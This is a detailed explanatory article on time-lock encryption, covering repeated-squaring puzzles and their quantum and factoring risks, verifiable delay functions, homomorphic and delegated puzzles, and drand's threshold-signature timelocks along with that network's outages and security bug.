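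The gap between the number of qubits required and the number available is wide, but both numbers are changing. Gidney's estimate cut the requirement by a factor of 20 without any improvement in hardware. IBM aims to have a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033, and Quantinuum, another manufacturer, hopes to have a fully error-corrected one by 2029, according to Jacobs.

### An attacker can store the puzzle and wait

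The creator of a published time lock can't simply replace its keys when a method starts to look weak, as a website can, because attackers may already have copies of the puzzle and the encrypted data. Security agencies also worry about attackers storing ordinary encrypted traffic until they can break it, a tactic that ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* calls "harvest now, decrypt later".

Unlike ordinary encryption, a time lock only has to resist attack until its opening date, so it doesn't matter if someone factors the modulus later. A 30-day lock made today is at risk only from methods that someone has now or finds within the month. Even Gidney's hypothetical machine couldn't open a one-day lock early, because it would need five days. A 30-year lock has to survive every discovery of the next three decades, including any kept secret.

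In 2024, the US standards agency NIST recommended phasing out RSA and similar systems after 2030, as Jacobs reports. Any squaring puzzle meant to stay closed well beyond 2030 relies on mathematics that governments are already abandoning for long-lived secrets. A 3072-bit or 4096-bit modulus resists ordinary computers for longer but would delay a capable quantum computer only slightly.

The cipher that protects the data also needs to be chosen with future attacks in mind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The attack does not affect full AES, which scrambles the data for more rounds.

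### Primes that the creator keeps or leaks

Anyone who gets hold of the primes can unlock the data at once, without a mathematical breakthrough. Outsiders can't check whether the creator has erased them. Even an honest creator may leave them in a computer's memory, where a thief could steal them or a court could order the creator to hand them over.

Bad random numbers can also reveal the primes. If two moduli share a prime, anyone can find it by calculating their greatest common divisor, which is easy even for huge numbers. For example, 253 is 11 × 23 and 391 is 17 × 23. Repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger ends at 23, and dividing each modulus by 23 gives the other two primes.

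ITPro's *Millions of RSA encryption keys could be vulnerable to attack* reports that the security company Keyfactor collected hundreds of millions of RSA keys from the internet and found that about 1 in 172 certificates was vulnerable to this attack. The problem was mainly in small connected devices with poor sources of randomness. Someone who creates a time lock on an ordinary, well-maintained computer is unlikely to have this problem. But the modulus is public for the whole delay, so an attacker can keep comparing it with every new key.

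### A modulus whose factors nobody knows

Several people can generate a modulus together so that none of them ever learns its factors. Boneh and Franklin (1997), in *Efficient Generation of Shared RSA Keys*, gave the first practical method. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Each participant picks two secret numbers. The sum of everyone's first numbers is the candidate for *p*, and the sum of the second numbers is the candidate for *q*.
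2. The participants calculate *n* = *pq* together, exchanging disguised values that reveal *n* but not *p* or *q*.
3. They test together whether *n* is the product of exactly two primes. If it isn't, they start again.
4. Each participant erases their secret numbers.

The test in step 3 is possible because φ(*n*) depends only on *n* and the sum of the secrets. Each participant can raise a public number to the power of their own secrets, and multiplying the results adds the exponents.

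The method is slow because most attempts fail. About 1 in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so the chance that two random ones are both prime is about 1 in 500,000. Participants improve the odds by avoiding candidates with small prime factors. Boneh and Franklin also assumed that participants follow the instructions and that fewer than half of them pool what they know. *Diogenes* (Chen, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for thousands of participants that stays secure even if all but one of them cheat, so one person who erases their secrets is enough to protect the modulus.

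Joint generation of the modulus leaves no one with the shortcut, including the lock's creator, so making a 30-day lock first takes 30 days of squarings. Cap's method makes many puzzles from one precomputed result, so the squarings need to be done only once if someone publishes that result for everyone to use. Each lock's creator then only has to erase the random number they picked. A ten-year lock would still take about ten years to prepare, unless the participants calculated the shared result together before erasing their secrets. General techniques for joint computation make that possible in principle, but the procedure would be longer and more complicated.

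Sharing a modulus also means that an attacker who factors it, or who persuades every participant to cooperate, can open every lock made with it. If each creator uses a separate modulus, the attacker has to factor them one at a time or in batches.

### Groups without secret primes

Class groups, the other main candidate for a group of hidden order, need no such ceremony. A class group is built from expressions of the form *ax*² + *bxy* + *cy*² that share a fixed negative value of *b*² − 4*ac*. For 2*x*² + *xy* + 3*y*², that value is 1 − 24 = −23. Infinitely many expressions have this value, but a simple procedure reduces each of them to one of three, so the group has order 3.

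With an order of only 3, a solver can skip any number of squarings. Ten squarings raise an element to the power 1024, and 1024 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the result is the original element. Negative numbers with more digits make the order much harder to find. Beullens, Kleinjung and Vercauteren (2019) calculated it for a 154-digit number in *CSI-FiSh*. The best known methods for finding the order are slower than those for factoring a modulus of the same length.

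As with a jointly generated modulus, the creator has no shortcut. Here, nobody even has secrets that could be used in a joint calculation and then erased. Each squaring is also more complicated than squaring modulo *n*, and engineers have put less effort into speeding it up. That leaves more room for a specialist to work faster than the creator estimated.

Class groups don't protect against quantum computers either. Shor's period-finding method works in any group of this kind whose elements a computer can multiply, and a solver who knows the period of the starting element can skip the delay.

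### Locks built on lattices

A long-lasting lock should ideally rely on mathematics that quantum computers can't easily attack. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and several problems about finding short distances between its points seem hard even for quantum computers. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices* (Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, 2024) uses one of these problems to build the puzzle whose creator does work proportional to the square root of *t*.

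The delay in Agrawal and colleagues' scheme can come from any function that has to run step by step, such as a hash, rather than from the lattice problem. The lattice problem hides the computation, as the randomized encodings of Bitansky and colleagues do, so that the solver has to carry it out to get the key. This problem, called *learning with errors*, is to find a list of secret numbers from many linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. The scheme needs a stronger version, in which the problem stays hard even after someone publishes an encrypted copy of the secret numbers that those same numbers can decrypt.

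They also describe a version in which the creator's work grows only with the logarithm of *t*, once someone has completed a public preparation that takes work proportional to *t*. The preparation uses no secret values, so nobody has to be trusted to erase anything. After it is done, the creator saves nearly as much work as with the 1996 puzzle.

Getting the delay itself from a lattice has proved riskier. Lai and Malavolta (2023) proposed a chain in which each step writes a list of numbers in binary and then multiplies the digits by a fixed public table. Their security proof had to assume that approximate solutions, which can use any fairly small numbers in place of the binary digits, are also slow to find. Peikert and Tang (2024) broke that assumption within a year in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*. Their attack finds acceptable approximate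 solutions in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a solver with enough processors hardly has to wait.

Lai and Malavolta had used the assumption to build a scheme for proving that someone had done a long computation, and Peikert and Tang also broke a nearly identical version of that scheme. The attack doesn't apply to Agrawal and colleagues' puzzle, which can use a different step-by-step function. But it shows how quickly a new sequentiality assumption can fail once specialists examine it, whereas repeated squaring has survived since 1996.

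On 30 November 2026, Anthropic also published four papers on lattice problems, again from work with unreleased models. One gives a faster quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra symmetry allows smaller keys. The attack is far from practical. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports an estimate by Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the current standards. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to the announcement reproduced in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. That is mildly encouraging for the puzzle of Agrawal and colleagues, because ordinary learning with errors uses unstructured lattices.

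A group of more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the papers recommended combining methods with different mathematical foundations. A time lock's creator can do this by splitting the content key into two random-looking halves that give the key when combined by exclusive-or. The creator locks one half with a squaring puzzle and the other with a hash chain of the same length. A solver can work on both at once, so the delay hardly changes, but an attacker who factors the modulus gets only one half and still has to finish the chain. The creator, however, has to compute the whole hash chain. If either half can't be recovered, because of a mistake in making it or a lost file, the data stays locked.

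## How can the lock and the work of opening it be checked?

A mistake in making a lock may go unnoticed until someone has done all the squarings. In the small puzzle modulo 253 from the earlier sections, the solver subtracts 71 from the published number, 171, to find the content key, 100. If the creator had published 172 by mistake, the solver would have got 101, which would not decrypt the data. A fraudster could also publish a random number on purpose. In a real lock, the solver can't tell a correct number from a wrong one until the last squaring, because both look random.

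The solver's computer may also get a squaring wrong during years of work, and every later number will then almost certainly be wrong. If the final key doesn't open the file, that failure alone doesn't show whether the puzzle's maker or the solver made the mistake. The 1996 puzzle has no built-in check on either of them, but cryptographers have since found ways to check both.

### Proving that the lock will open

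In *Timed Commitments* (2000), Boneh and Naor showed how a recipient can check the creator's work. In an ordinary commitment, the sender fixes a message without showing it, can't change it later and is the only one who can open it. The recipient of a timed commitment can also force it open, and gets a proof at the start that a set number of squarings will be enough to do so.

The main use of timed commitments was signing contracts. Suppose two people who distrust each other want to exchange signatures, and neither wants to go first. If one quits halfway, both need a similar amount of time to recover the missing signature, even if one has far more computers.

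The number of squarings in this design is a power of two. The creator publishes the numbers a solver would reach after 1, 2, 4, 8 squarings and so on, up to the end of the chain. If the small puzzle had eight squarings instead of ten, the list would be 4, 16, 9 and 31. A lock with 2^40 squarings, which would take about 30 days on the laptop that Cap timed, needs a list of only 41 numbers.

The numbers in the example are 2^2, 2^4, 2^16 and 2^256, so each exponent is the square of the one before. If the creator can prove this for every link, the last number must be right, and nobody has to do the squarings to confirm it. For the link from 9 to 31, the creator has to show that the same exponent, 16, turns 2 into 9 and 9 into 31:

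1. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and seals it in an ordinary commitment.
2. The creator picks a secret random number, say 5, and sends 2^5, which is 32, and 9^5, which leaves 100 modulo 253.
3. The checker reveals the 3.
4. The creator replies with 3 × 16 + 5 = 53.
5. The checker tests whether 2^53 matches 32 × 9^3, and whether 9^53 matches 100 × 31^3. Both sides leave 52 in the first test and 25 in the second.

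If the list had a wrong number in place of 31, a creator who hadn't guessed the 3 in advance would almost always fail one of the tests.

Anyone can see that the exponent here is 16. In a real lock, the later exponents are far too long to write down, so the creator uses the trapdoor to calculate shortened versions. Publishing a shortened exponent would let anyone factor *n*, so the creator disguises it by adding the secret random number in step 4.

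In the basic version, a dishonest creator can fool the checker about once in 128 attempts. Boneh and Naor therefore run the test ten times in parallel, which cuts the chance to less than one in 10^21. The checker does at most about 1,000 exponentiations, which take roughly seven seconds on Cap's laptop. One run is enough if the creator first proves that *n* is the product of two large primes of a suitable kind.

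The list gives the solver a head start. A solver who sees 4, 16, 9 and 31 can begin at 9, which is halfway along the chain. The creator has to double the number of squarings to make up for this, but doing so takes almost no extra work.

The list also reveals the last number in the chain, so the creator can't use that number to mask the message, as the 1996 puzzle does. Instead, the creator combines each bit of the message with the last binary digit of one of the numbers just before the end, which are 81, 236 and 36 in the example. Getting from 31, the last number, back to 36 means taking a square root modulo *n*, which is as hard as factoring *n*.

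### A sound lock can hold a useless key

The proof guarantees only that the squarings will produce one particular string of bits. That string might not be the key to the published file, and even if it is, the decrypted file might contain only noise.

Boneh and Naor avoid this problem for signatures by defining a contract as signed once someone can produce the sealed string, whatever that string is. Later designs make it possible to prove that the sealed message is an ordinary signature on a particular text.

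A data file has no such built-in test. The creator can publish a hash of the content key, which lets a solver confirm the key at the end, but until then nobody can tell it from the hash of a useless key. General methods exist for proving facts about encrypted data without revealing the data, and a creator could in principle use them to show that the sealed key opens the file and that the contents pass some test. But larger files require more computation, and someone has to write the test as a program. A program can check whether a file is a valid image, but not whether an archive of diplomatic cables is genuine and complete, so readers still have to trust the creator or someone who inspected the data before it was sealed.

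The checker in the steps above also has to exchange messages with the creator, but many readers of a public lock will arrive years later. Newer designs replace the checker's random number with a hash of the creator's messages, so the creator can publish the proof alongside the lock. Castagnos, Laguillaumie and Malavolta found that practical timed commitments also relied on a trusted setup and worked poorly with many participants.

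### Catching an error before it wastes years

When Rivest published LCS35, his 35-year puzzle, he warned that an undetected error in year 3 could waste the next 32 years of computing. He passed on a remedy from Adi Shamir, quoted in *Time-lock encryption*, in which the solver picks a small prime, *c*, and does all the squarings modulo *c* × *n* instead of *n*.

If *c* = 7, the new modulus is 7 × 253 = 1771. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 1771 gives 324. Dividing 324 by 253 leaves a remainder of 71, which is the answer to the puzzle, and dividing 324 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

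The solver can calculate separately what the second remainder should be, because anyone can use the shortcut when the modulus is a known prime. The exponent 1024 leaves 4 when divided by 7 − 1 = 6, so the second remainder should be the same as when 2^4 = 16 is divided by 7, which is 2.

A faulty squaring will usually make both remainders wrong. A random error has about a one-in-seven chance of passing this check, but only about one in a quadrillion with the 50-bit prime that Shamir suggested. The extra 50 bits add one 64-bit word to a 2048-bit modulus, which raises the number of word multiplications per squaring by about 6%, from 528 to 561. A solver who saves a copy after each successful check only has to return to the latest copy when a check fails.

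The method protects an honest solver, but others can't rely on it, because someone who has done no squarings could report 100, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

### Proving the answer to someone else

If the key opens the file, the squarings need no further proof. A proof is useful when the key fails, because it can show that the solver did the work correctly and the creator's lock was at fault. Someone who takes over a computation after five years can also use a proof to check the number they inherit before working from it for another five.

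Verifiable delay functions provide this kind of proof. A plain hash chain doesn't qualify, because the only general way to check it is to recompute it. In June 2018, two cryptographers independently showed how a solver can prove that the result of repeated squaring is correct without knowing the factors of *n*.

The proof in Wesolowski's *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (2018) is a single number. In the small puzzle, the solver claims that squaring 2 ten times, which gives 2^1024, leaves 71 modulo 253:

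1. The checker sends a random prime, say 7.
2. The solver divides 1024 by 7, which gives 146 with 2 left over.
3. The solver calculates 2^146 modulo 253 as the proof. Since 146 = 128 + 16 + 2, and those powers of 2 leave 36, 9 and 4, the result is 36 × 9 × 4 = 1,296, which leaves 31.
4. The checker finds that 1024 leaves 2 when divided by 7, then calculates 31^7 × 2^2 modulo 253. Here 31^7 leaves 81, and 81 × 4 = 324, which leaves 71 as claimed.

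The check works because raising 2^146 to the 7th power gives 2^1022, and multiplying by 2^2 gives 2^1024. For a real lock, the exponent 2^*t* would have about a trillion binary digits, but the checker needs only its remainder after division by the prime. The checker can find it in about 40 steps by repeated squaring modulo that prime.

The solver must not know the prime before giving the answer. Someone who knew it would be 7 could pick any number as the proof, say 5, and calculate a matching answer from it. Here 5^7 × 2^2 leaves a remainder of 45, so the checker would accept 45. To do without a live checker, the solver can derive the prime from a hash of the answer, so that changing the answer also changes the prime.

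A solver who gives a wrong answer before learning that the prime is 7 must then find a 7th root, modulo *n*, of a number that depends on the error. Nobody knows how to do this without the factors of *n* when *n* and the random prime are large, but its difficulty is a further unproved assumption. One easy cheat is to submit 182 and 222, the negatives of 71 and 31 modulo 253, which also pass the check. Designers can block this by treating a number and its negative as the same.

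Pietrzak (2018), in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, repeatedly halves the number of squarings to be checked. Suppose the solver claims that ten squarings take 2 to 71. The solver reveals the halfway number, 81, which splits the claim into two, that five squarings take 2 to 81 and that five more take 81 to 71. The checker picks a random number, say 3, to merge the two claims. The new starting number is 2^3 × 81, which leaves a remainder of 142, and the new answer is 81^3 × 71, which leaves 144. The checker now has only to confirm that five squarings take 142 to 144, and they do, passing through 177, 210, 78 and 12. If either of the two claims were false, the merged one would almost certainly be false too. Forty rounds of halving reduce 2^40 squarings to one.

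For a lock of that length with a 2048-bit modulus, Pietrzak estimates that the proof is about 10 kilobytes and that checking it takes about 12,000 multiplications, which Cap's laptop could do in about 30 milliseconds. Making the proof is 8,000 times faster than solving the puzzle, so it adds about five minutes to 30 days of squarings. Wesolowski's proof is only 256 bytes and is quicker to check, but it takes longer to make. The extra work is very roughly a fortieth of the original computation, or 18 hours for the 30-day lock, though several processors can share some of it.

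Wesolowski's proof depends on roots being hard to find, so a creator who kept the two prime factors of *n* could "prove" any answer. Pietrzak's proof doesn't depend on this. If the primes are suitable, even someone who knows them has almost no chance of proving a false answer.

Neither proof shows that time has passed, because anyone with the primes can produce the right answer and a valid proof without doing the squarings. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *VORTEX* that a verifiable delay function doesn't generally hide a secret. But a lock based on squaring can still use either proof, because solving it takes the same computation as evaluating the delay function.

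### One puzzle in place of many

Suppose 10,000 people lock their votes until the polls close. With ordinary time-lock puzzles, counting the votes requires solving all 10,000 puzzles (Liu, Wang and Yiu, 2022). *Homomorphic Time-Lock Puzzles and Applications* (Malavolta and Thyagarajan, 2019) showed how to combine locked values first and then solve a single puzzle for the result.

The idea builds on the same arithmetic as Cap's method for making many puzzles from one precomputed result. In the small example, everyone knows *g* = 2 and *h* = 71, where *h* is *g* squared ten times. To lock a number *s*, a person picks a secret *r* and publishes two values, *g*^*r* and *h*^*r* × *s*, both modulo 253. The table shows what happens when two people do this and someone multiplies their puzzles together:

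| | Secret *r* | Locked number | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 5 | 8 | 86 |
| Second person | 4 | 6 | 16 | 142 |
| Combined puzzle | 7 | 30 | 128 | 68 |

Ten squarings turn 128 into 36. The solver then looks for the number that gives 68 when multiplied by 36, and finds 30, because 36 × 30 = 1,080, which leaves a remainder of 68. The solver has found the product of 5 and 6 by doing only the squarings needed for one puzzle.

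Counting votes requires a sum instead of a product, so the second value uses arithmetic modulo *n*², where raising 1 + *n* to the power *s* gives 1 + *sn*. With *n* = 253, for example, dividing 254² by 253² leaves a remainder of 507, which is 1 + 2 × 253. Multiplying two such powers adds their exponents, so multiplying all the locked votes produces a puzzle that contains the total.

Once votes are locked, voters cannot change or withhold them, and the votes can be counted without the voters' help. But anyone can still solve a single voter's puzzle and read that vote, so this does not keep votes secret permanently. A voter could also lock the number 1,000 instead of 1, so each vote needs a proof that it is valid.

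Brakerski (2019) presents puzzles that allow any calculation on the locked values, which had previously required program obfuscation. According to Abadi and colleagues, the overheads are high. For cases where people want every message instead of a total, Dujmovic, Garg and Malavolta's *Time-Lock Puzzles with Efficient Batch Solving* aims to open many puzzles for the work of one. Newcastle University's *Protect now, reveal later* (2025) notes that batching only suits messages due to open at the same time.

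### Paying someone else to do the squarings

In earlier chains of puzzles, each solution leads to the next puzzle, and the gaps between openings are equal. The delegated puzzles of Abadi and colleagues also allow unequal gaps and different creators. If one message should open after 24 hours and another after 40, the second puzzle needs only 16 more hours of squarings. With equal gaps, combining a 99-hour lock with a 100-hour one would take 100 puzzles, 98 of them dummies.

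Both the creator and the recipient can pass their work to helpers, and a *smart contract* handles the payment. This is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. The procedure for one message is as follows:

1. The creator encrypts the message with an extra key, gives that key to the recipient and sends the encrypted message to the first helper.
2. The first helper locks the encrypted message in a puzzle together with a random number, and records a hash of the two in the contract.
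3. The recipient deposits the payment and sets a deadline, which allows for the speed of the second helper's hardware and for delays on the blockchain.
4. The second helper does the squarings and submits the encrypted message and the random number.
5. The contract hashes what it receives. If the hash matches and the deadline hasn't passed, it pays the second helper. Otherwise it returns the money to the recipient.
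6. The recipient decrypts the message with the extra key.

The second helper can't read the message or get paid for a wrong answer. In an earlier outsourcing scheme, colluding solvers could submit wrong results with invalid proofs and still get paid. The new contract needs only a hash to check the answer, because the first helper knew the correct answer when making the puzzle. This takes much less computation than checking a verifiable delay function.

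The first helper needs more trust. Abadi and colleagues assume this helper follows the instructions. If the hash doesn't match the puzzle, the second helper does all the squarings for nothing. The first helper also has the encrypted message from the start, and the recipient has the extra key, so together they could read the message immediately. A creator who makes the puzzle without a helper avoids this risk and can still let the recipient pay someone to solve it.

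In tests on a 2021 MacBook Pro, the researchers made batches of puzzles that were due to open one second apart. The table compares the solver's time for a chain with the time one processor would need for separate puzzles:

| Puzzles | Chained | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 100 | 108 seconds | 85 minutes |
| 1,000 | 18 minutes | 5.8 days (estimated) |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 1.5 years (estimated) |

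These savings come from chaining, whereas delegation moves the work to someone else's computer. With 10,000 puzzles, delegation cut the creator's computing time from about 18 seconds to 0.13, the 99% reduction that Newcastle University reports. The recipient did no squarings, because the second helper did them all. The creator's saving would hardly matter for a single lock, since making one puzzle takes so little time. The recipient could gain much more by hiring a helper with faster hardware. Abadi and colleagues estimate that a published FPGA design would be about 15 times as fast as the best ordinary processor they tested.

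The reported contract cost of 0.2 cents per puzzle is for setting up 10,000 puzzles on Polygon, a low-cost blockchain network, at August 2024 prices. Recording each answer adds about a cent. On the main Ethereum network, a single puzzle would have cost about $3 in total. The helper's fee for the squarings is extra, and for a lock lasting years it would probably be much larger.

A creator can also add puzzles to the chain later, setting their difficulty by the current speed of the fastest hardware. This would reduce the risk of a wrong forecast like Rivest's, but the creator would have to keep the primes and could therefore open every puzzle in the chain early.

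The payment gives the second helper a reason to finish on time but can't force them to. They might go out of business, or accept a larger sum from someone who wants the message to stay locked. The recipient would get the deposit back, but someone else would have to finish the squarings, or start over if the helper hadn't shared any intermediate results.

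## Can trustees or a network keep the date instead?

Trustees can publish a key at a set minute, so readers don't have to compute the squarings or deal with uncertainty about hardware. But the creator has to trust them to keep the key secret until then and to still be operating when it's due.

### Trustees who store nothing

In May's proposal, each escrow agent stored a piece of every customer's key. Rivest and colleagues wanted trustees that didn't have to look after anything for their customers. Each of their trustees publishes a fresh secret at fixed times, say at the start of every hour, and signs it so that nobody can forge one. A trustee knows its own future secrets, so it can encrypt something today with the secret it will publish in ten years. A lock works as follows:

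1. The creator encrypts the data with a content key, then splits that key into shares. A fixed number of shares, the *threshold*, is enough to rebuild the key.
2. The creator sends one share to each trustee, along with the intended opening time.
3. Each trustee encrypts its share with the secret it will publish at that time and sends back the result.
4. The creator publishes the encrypted data and the encrypted shares, and erases the content key.
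5. When the time comes, the trustees publish their secrets as usual. Anyone can then decrypt the shares and rebuild the key.

In 1979, Shamir worked out how to split a key. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. The creator picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates 42 + 17*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which gives shares of 59, 76 and 93. Two points determine a line, so anyone with the first two shares can follow the line back to *x* = 0, where 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. If the creator does the arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, a single share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that share. A threshold of three requires a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds require polynomials of higher degree.

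A higher threshold makes early opening less likely but failed release more likely. With a threshold of five out of eight trustees, the lock opens early if five sell their secrets and stays shut if four disappear. Raising the threshold to seven makes a leak much less likely, but then losing just two trustees keeps the lock shut.

Rivest and colleagues also made each published secret reveal all the earlier ones. The trustee picks a random secret for some distant date and works backwards, applying a one-way function to each secret to get the one for the hour before. A reader who arrives years late needs only the latest secret, but nobody can reverse the function to find the next one.

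The trustees see the shares in step 2, so dishonest ones could keep them and pool them immediately. A second version of the scheme avoids this. Each trustee publishes a list of public keys in advance, one for every future date, and releases the matching private key on the day. The creator encrypts the shares with these keys without contacting anyone. The drawback is that the list can be long. Rivest and colleagues calculated that one 200-byte key for each day of the next fifty years takes up about 3.6 megabytes. A new key every three seconds would need about 105 gigabytes.

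They thought a trustee's job was simple enough for a small tamper-proof device to do. *Time-lock encryption* questions this idea because Intel's SGX, a protected area in its processors that the company proposed using as a timer, has a long history of security flaws.

### A network that signs the time

The modern version replaces the list of keys with a single public key that works for every future date. It runs on drand, a network that publishes a new random number at fixed times for users, such as lotteries and blockchains, who need one that nobody could have rigged. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations formed in 2019, runs the network's computers, or *nodes*.

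Each random number is a digital signature. The network divides time into numbered *rounds*, and in each round the members jointly sign the round number. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler showed in *tlock* that the same signatures can open time locks.

The signatures use points on an *elliptic curve*. A computer can add two points or multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the number from the result. To sign round ρ, the signer hashes ρ to get a point *H* and multiplies *H* by a secret number *s*.

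No member of drand knows *s*. Each has only a share, as in the example with the line. If *s* is 42, the first two members publish 59*H* and 76*H*, and anyone can then calculate the signature, 2 × 59*H* − 76*H* = 42*H*, without anyone ever calculating 42 itself.

The members also create *s* without anyone choosing it. Each member draws a random line and sends every other member a point on it. Each member then adds up the points it receives, which gives it a point on the sum of all the lines. Nobody knows *s*, the value where that summed line starts, because nobody has seen all the individual lines.

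### Locking data to a future round

tlock relies on *identity-based encryption*, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. A sender could encrypt a message to an email address, and an authority with a master key would calculate the private key for that address and give it to the owner. In the version by Boneh and Franklin, the private key for a piece of text is identical to the authority's signature on it. In tlock, the text is a round number and the authority is drand, so drand publishes a private key every time it signs a round.

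The scheme needs one more tool, a *pairing*. This operation, *e*, takes a point from each of two groups and produces an element of a third. Multipliers on the points become exponents on the result:

e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab)

Suppose again that drand's secret is 42. Its public key is *P* = 42*G*, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone knows. The steps are:

1. The creator works out the round number for the chosen date and hashes it to get *H*.
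2. The creator picks a secret random number, say 5, and publishes 5*G*.
3. The creator calculates e(42*G*, *H*)^5, which equals e(*G*, *H*)^210, and uses a hash of it to mask the content key.
4. When the round arrives, drand publishes 42*H*.
5. The reader calculates e(5*G*, 42*H*). This is also e(*G*, *H*)^210, so it removes the mask.

Before step 4, an outsider has 42*G*, 5*G* and *H*, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the mask from them. In the real scheme, the creator derives the number in step 2 from the content key and a second random number, and the reader recalculates it at the end to check that nobody has altered the lock.

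The current chain of rounds, called quicknet, began on 23 August 2023 and has a round every three seconds, or 28,800 a day (drand, 2023), so converting a date into a round number takes only simple arithmetic. In early December 2026, the prize-draw website *Random winners anyone can check* assigned round 34,468,412 to a draw at 10:50 UTC. Someone who wants to lock a file until the same minute ten years later adds 3,653 days' worth of rounds and encrypts to round 139,674,812.

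Gailly and colleagues' faster program locked 539 keys per second and opened 1,014 on a desktop processor. The web browser version locked 26 per second and opened 56.

drand does no extra work for any of this and can't tell that a lock exists. One signature opens every lock set for its round, whether there are two or two million. As a result, nobody can ask the members to hold back a particular file, because they can stop it from opening only by withholding the signature from everyone.

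Somebody still has to fetch the signature and use it. Karam and Youssef's *A Time-Locked Message Capsule Platform Based on Threshold Networks* describes a website that automates this. Its server checks every second for messages that are due, decrypts them and notifies subscribers. Readers who arrive after drand has closed will need an old copy of the signature because, unlike in the 1996 scheme, later signatures don't reveal earlier ones. A year of quicknet's signatures, at 48 bytes each, takes up about 500 megabytes, so anyone can archive them.

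Such a network could also respond to events. Gailly and colleagues describe members signing a statement only once a condition is met, such as a minimum balance in an account. This is closer to what WikiLeaks wanted from its insurance file, since the members could sign "Assange has been arrested". But they would have to judge whether that was true, and drand itself signs only the number of each round.

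### How drand has held up

In October 2023, drand gave its threshold as 12 of 22 nodes and expected it to rise as more members joined. The network now has 15 independent organisations, according to its website. With a threshold of 12 of 22, a lock opens early if 12 nodes collude, and the network stops if 11 go offline. If some organisations run more than one node, fewer than 12 organisations could reach the threshold.

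The main network has been reliable. According to the same announcement, its nodes had published a value on an older chain every 30 seconds for three years without missing one. The published failures involved a test network, a retired chain and a software bug.

In February 2024, drand's test network, where prospective members prove themselves, stopped producing values shortly before a planned upgrade. Some nodes were already running new software, and at least one had fallen back to unencrypted connections. According to drand, this caused the errors other nodes saw when they tried to reach it. The developers released a patch, and the network caught up on the rounds it had missed.

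A stoppage of this kind delays a lock's opening but does not prevent it. Quicknet can produce a round every two seconds when it is behind, while a new one is due every three. It would therefore need two days to clear the backlog from a one-day stoppage.

A network may also retire the chain that a lock depends on. drand launched its first main chain suitable for time locks, fastnet, on 1 March 2023. Within months, someone checking its signatures with different software discovered that they didn't follow a forthcoming technical standard. The flaw didn't affect security, but it would have put off future users. *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* (Romailler, 2023) explains that running fastnet alongside its replacement, quicknet, would have increased the load on the nodes by 90%, while closing fastnet at once would have stranded everyone who used it. The League voted to wind fastnet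 down over several months.

Once a chain stops, nobody publishes the signatures for its later rounds. Romailler warned that the members would delete their shares, so any file locked to a later date would stay locked permanently. Creators could avoid this only by locking their data again on the new chain, which was impossible if they had erased the original, as they must to lock themselves out. drand doesn't know who its users are, so it couldn't warn them individually, and nobody can count the files that were lost.

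The League had planned to stop fastnet in December 2023, but later gave users until 31 October 2024 to leave, according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*. In the meantime, it planned to cut the committee from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8. Both failures would then take fewer nodes, because eight could open everything early and the loss of seven would stop the chain.

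The members could have avoided any failed release by publishing the secret key when they closed the chain, but that would have immediately opened every remaining lock, including ones meant to last for decades. When a network closes, its members have to either open the outstanding locks early or leave them shut forever, and a lock's creator can't know in advance which they will choose.

The software bug was potentially the most serious of the three. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a mistake in a version released in June 2024 that let one node's operator send commands on behalf of the others. A rogue member could have used this to expel the other nodes one by one, accept each change in their names, lower the threshold until its own nodes could meet it, and then calculate the secret key.

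A member called StorSwift reported the bug on 18 February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody had exploited the bug on a major network, because many people would have noticed the expulsions immediately. The bug had been in the code for eight months. Reviewers had read the code line by line but missed the bug among 70,000 lines of changes, and the project had no money to pay outsiders for finding bugs.

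Money also affects how long the network will last. The members run their nodes for free, and Protocol Labs, the company that looked after drand for four years, has moved the team into a separate private business, Randamu. This doesn't suggest that drand is about to close, but a 30-year lock needs drand, which began work in 2019, to keep running until the 2050s.

### A leak that nobody would see

The attack that McClurg describes would have been conspicuous because it used the network itself, but members could also collude in secret. Twelve of them could copy their shares to one computer, calculate *s* and use it to sign every future round in private. The network would carry on as normal, and neither the remaining members nor the owners of the locked files could detect the collusion.

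Making each signature depend on the previous one, as drand's older chain does, wouldn't help. Colluders who have *s* can calculate the whole chain privately, much faster than the network publishes it.

drand can replace all the shares without changing the public key, which also lets members join and leave. This hinders an attacker who steals shares over several years, because old and new shares don't work together. drand's *Security Model* recommends replacing them often. In the small example, the members would switch to a new line that also starts at 42, such as 42 + 30*x*. Modulo 101, the new shares are 72, 1 and 31. A thief with the first old share and the second new one would get 2 × 59 − 1 = 117, or 16 modulo 101, instead of 42.

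But two old shares still give 42, because replacing the shares doesn't change the key. Replacement protects the key only if enough of the old shares are gone. A ten-year lock therefore depends on every committee that served during those ten years, including members who left long ago and might still have a backup.

The best protection is to choose members who are unlikely to conspire or to face the same pressure. According to Gailly and colleagues, no more than 30% of the nodes run on any one cloud provider, and the United States, South America, Europe and Asia each have at least one. A single government would find it hard to compel twelve of them. But the creator of a lock can't choose the network's members or veto new ones, whereas the 1996 scheme lets the creator choose them.

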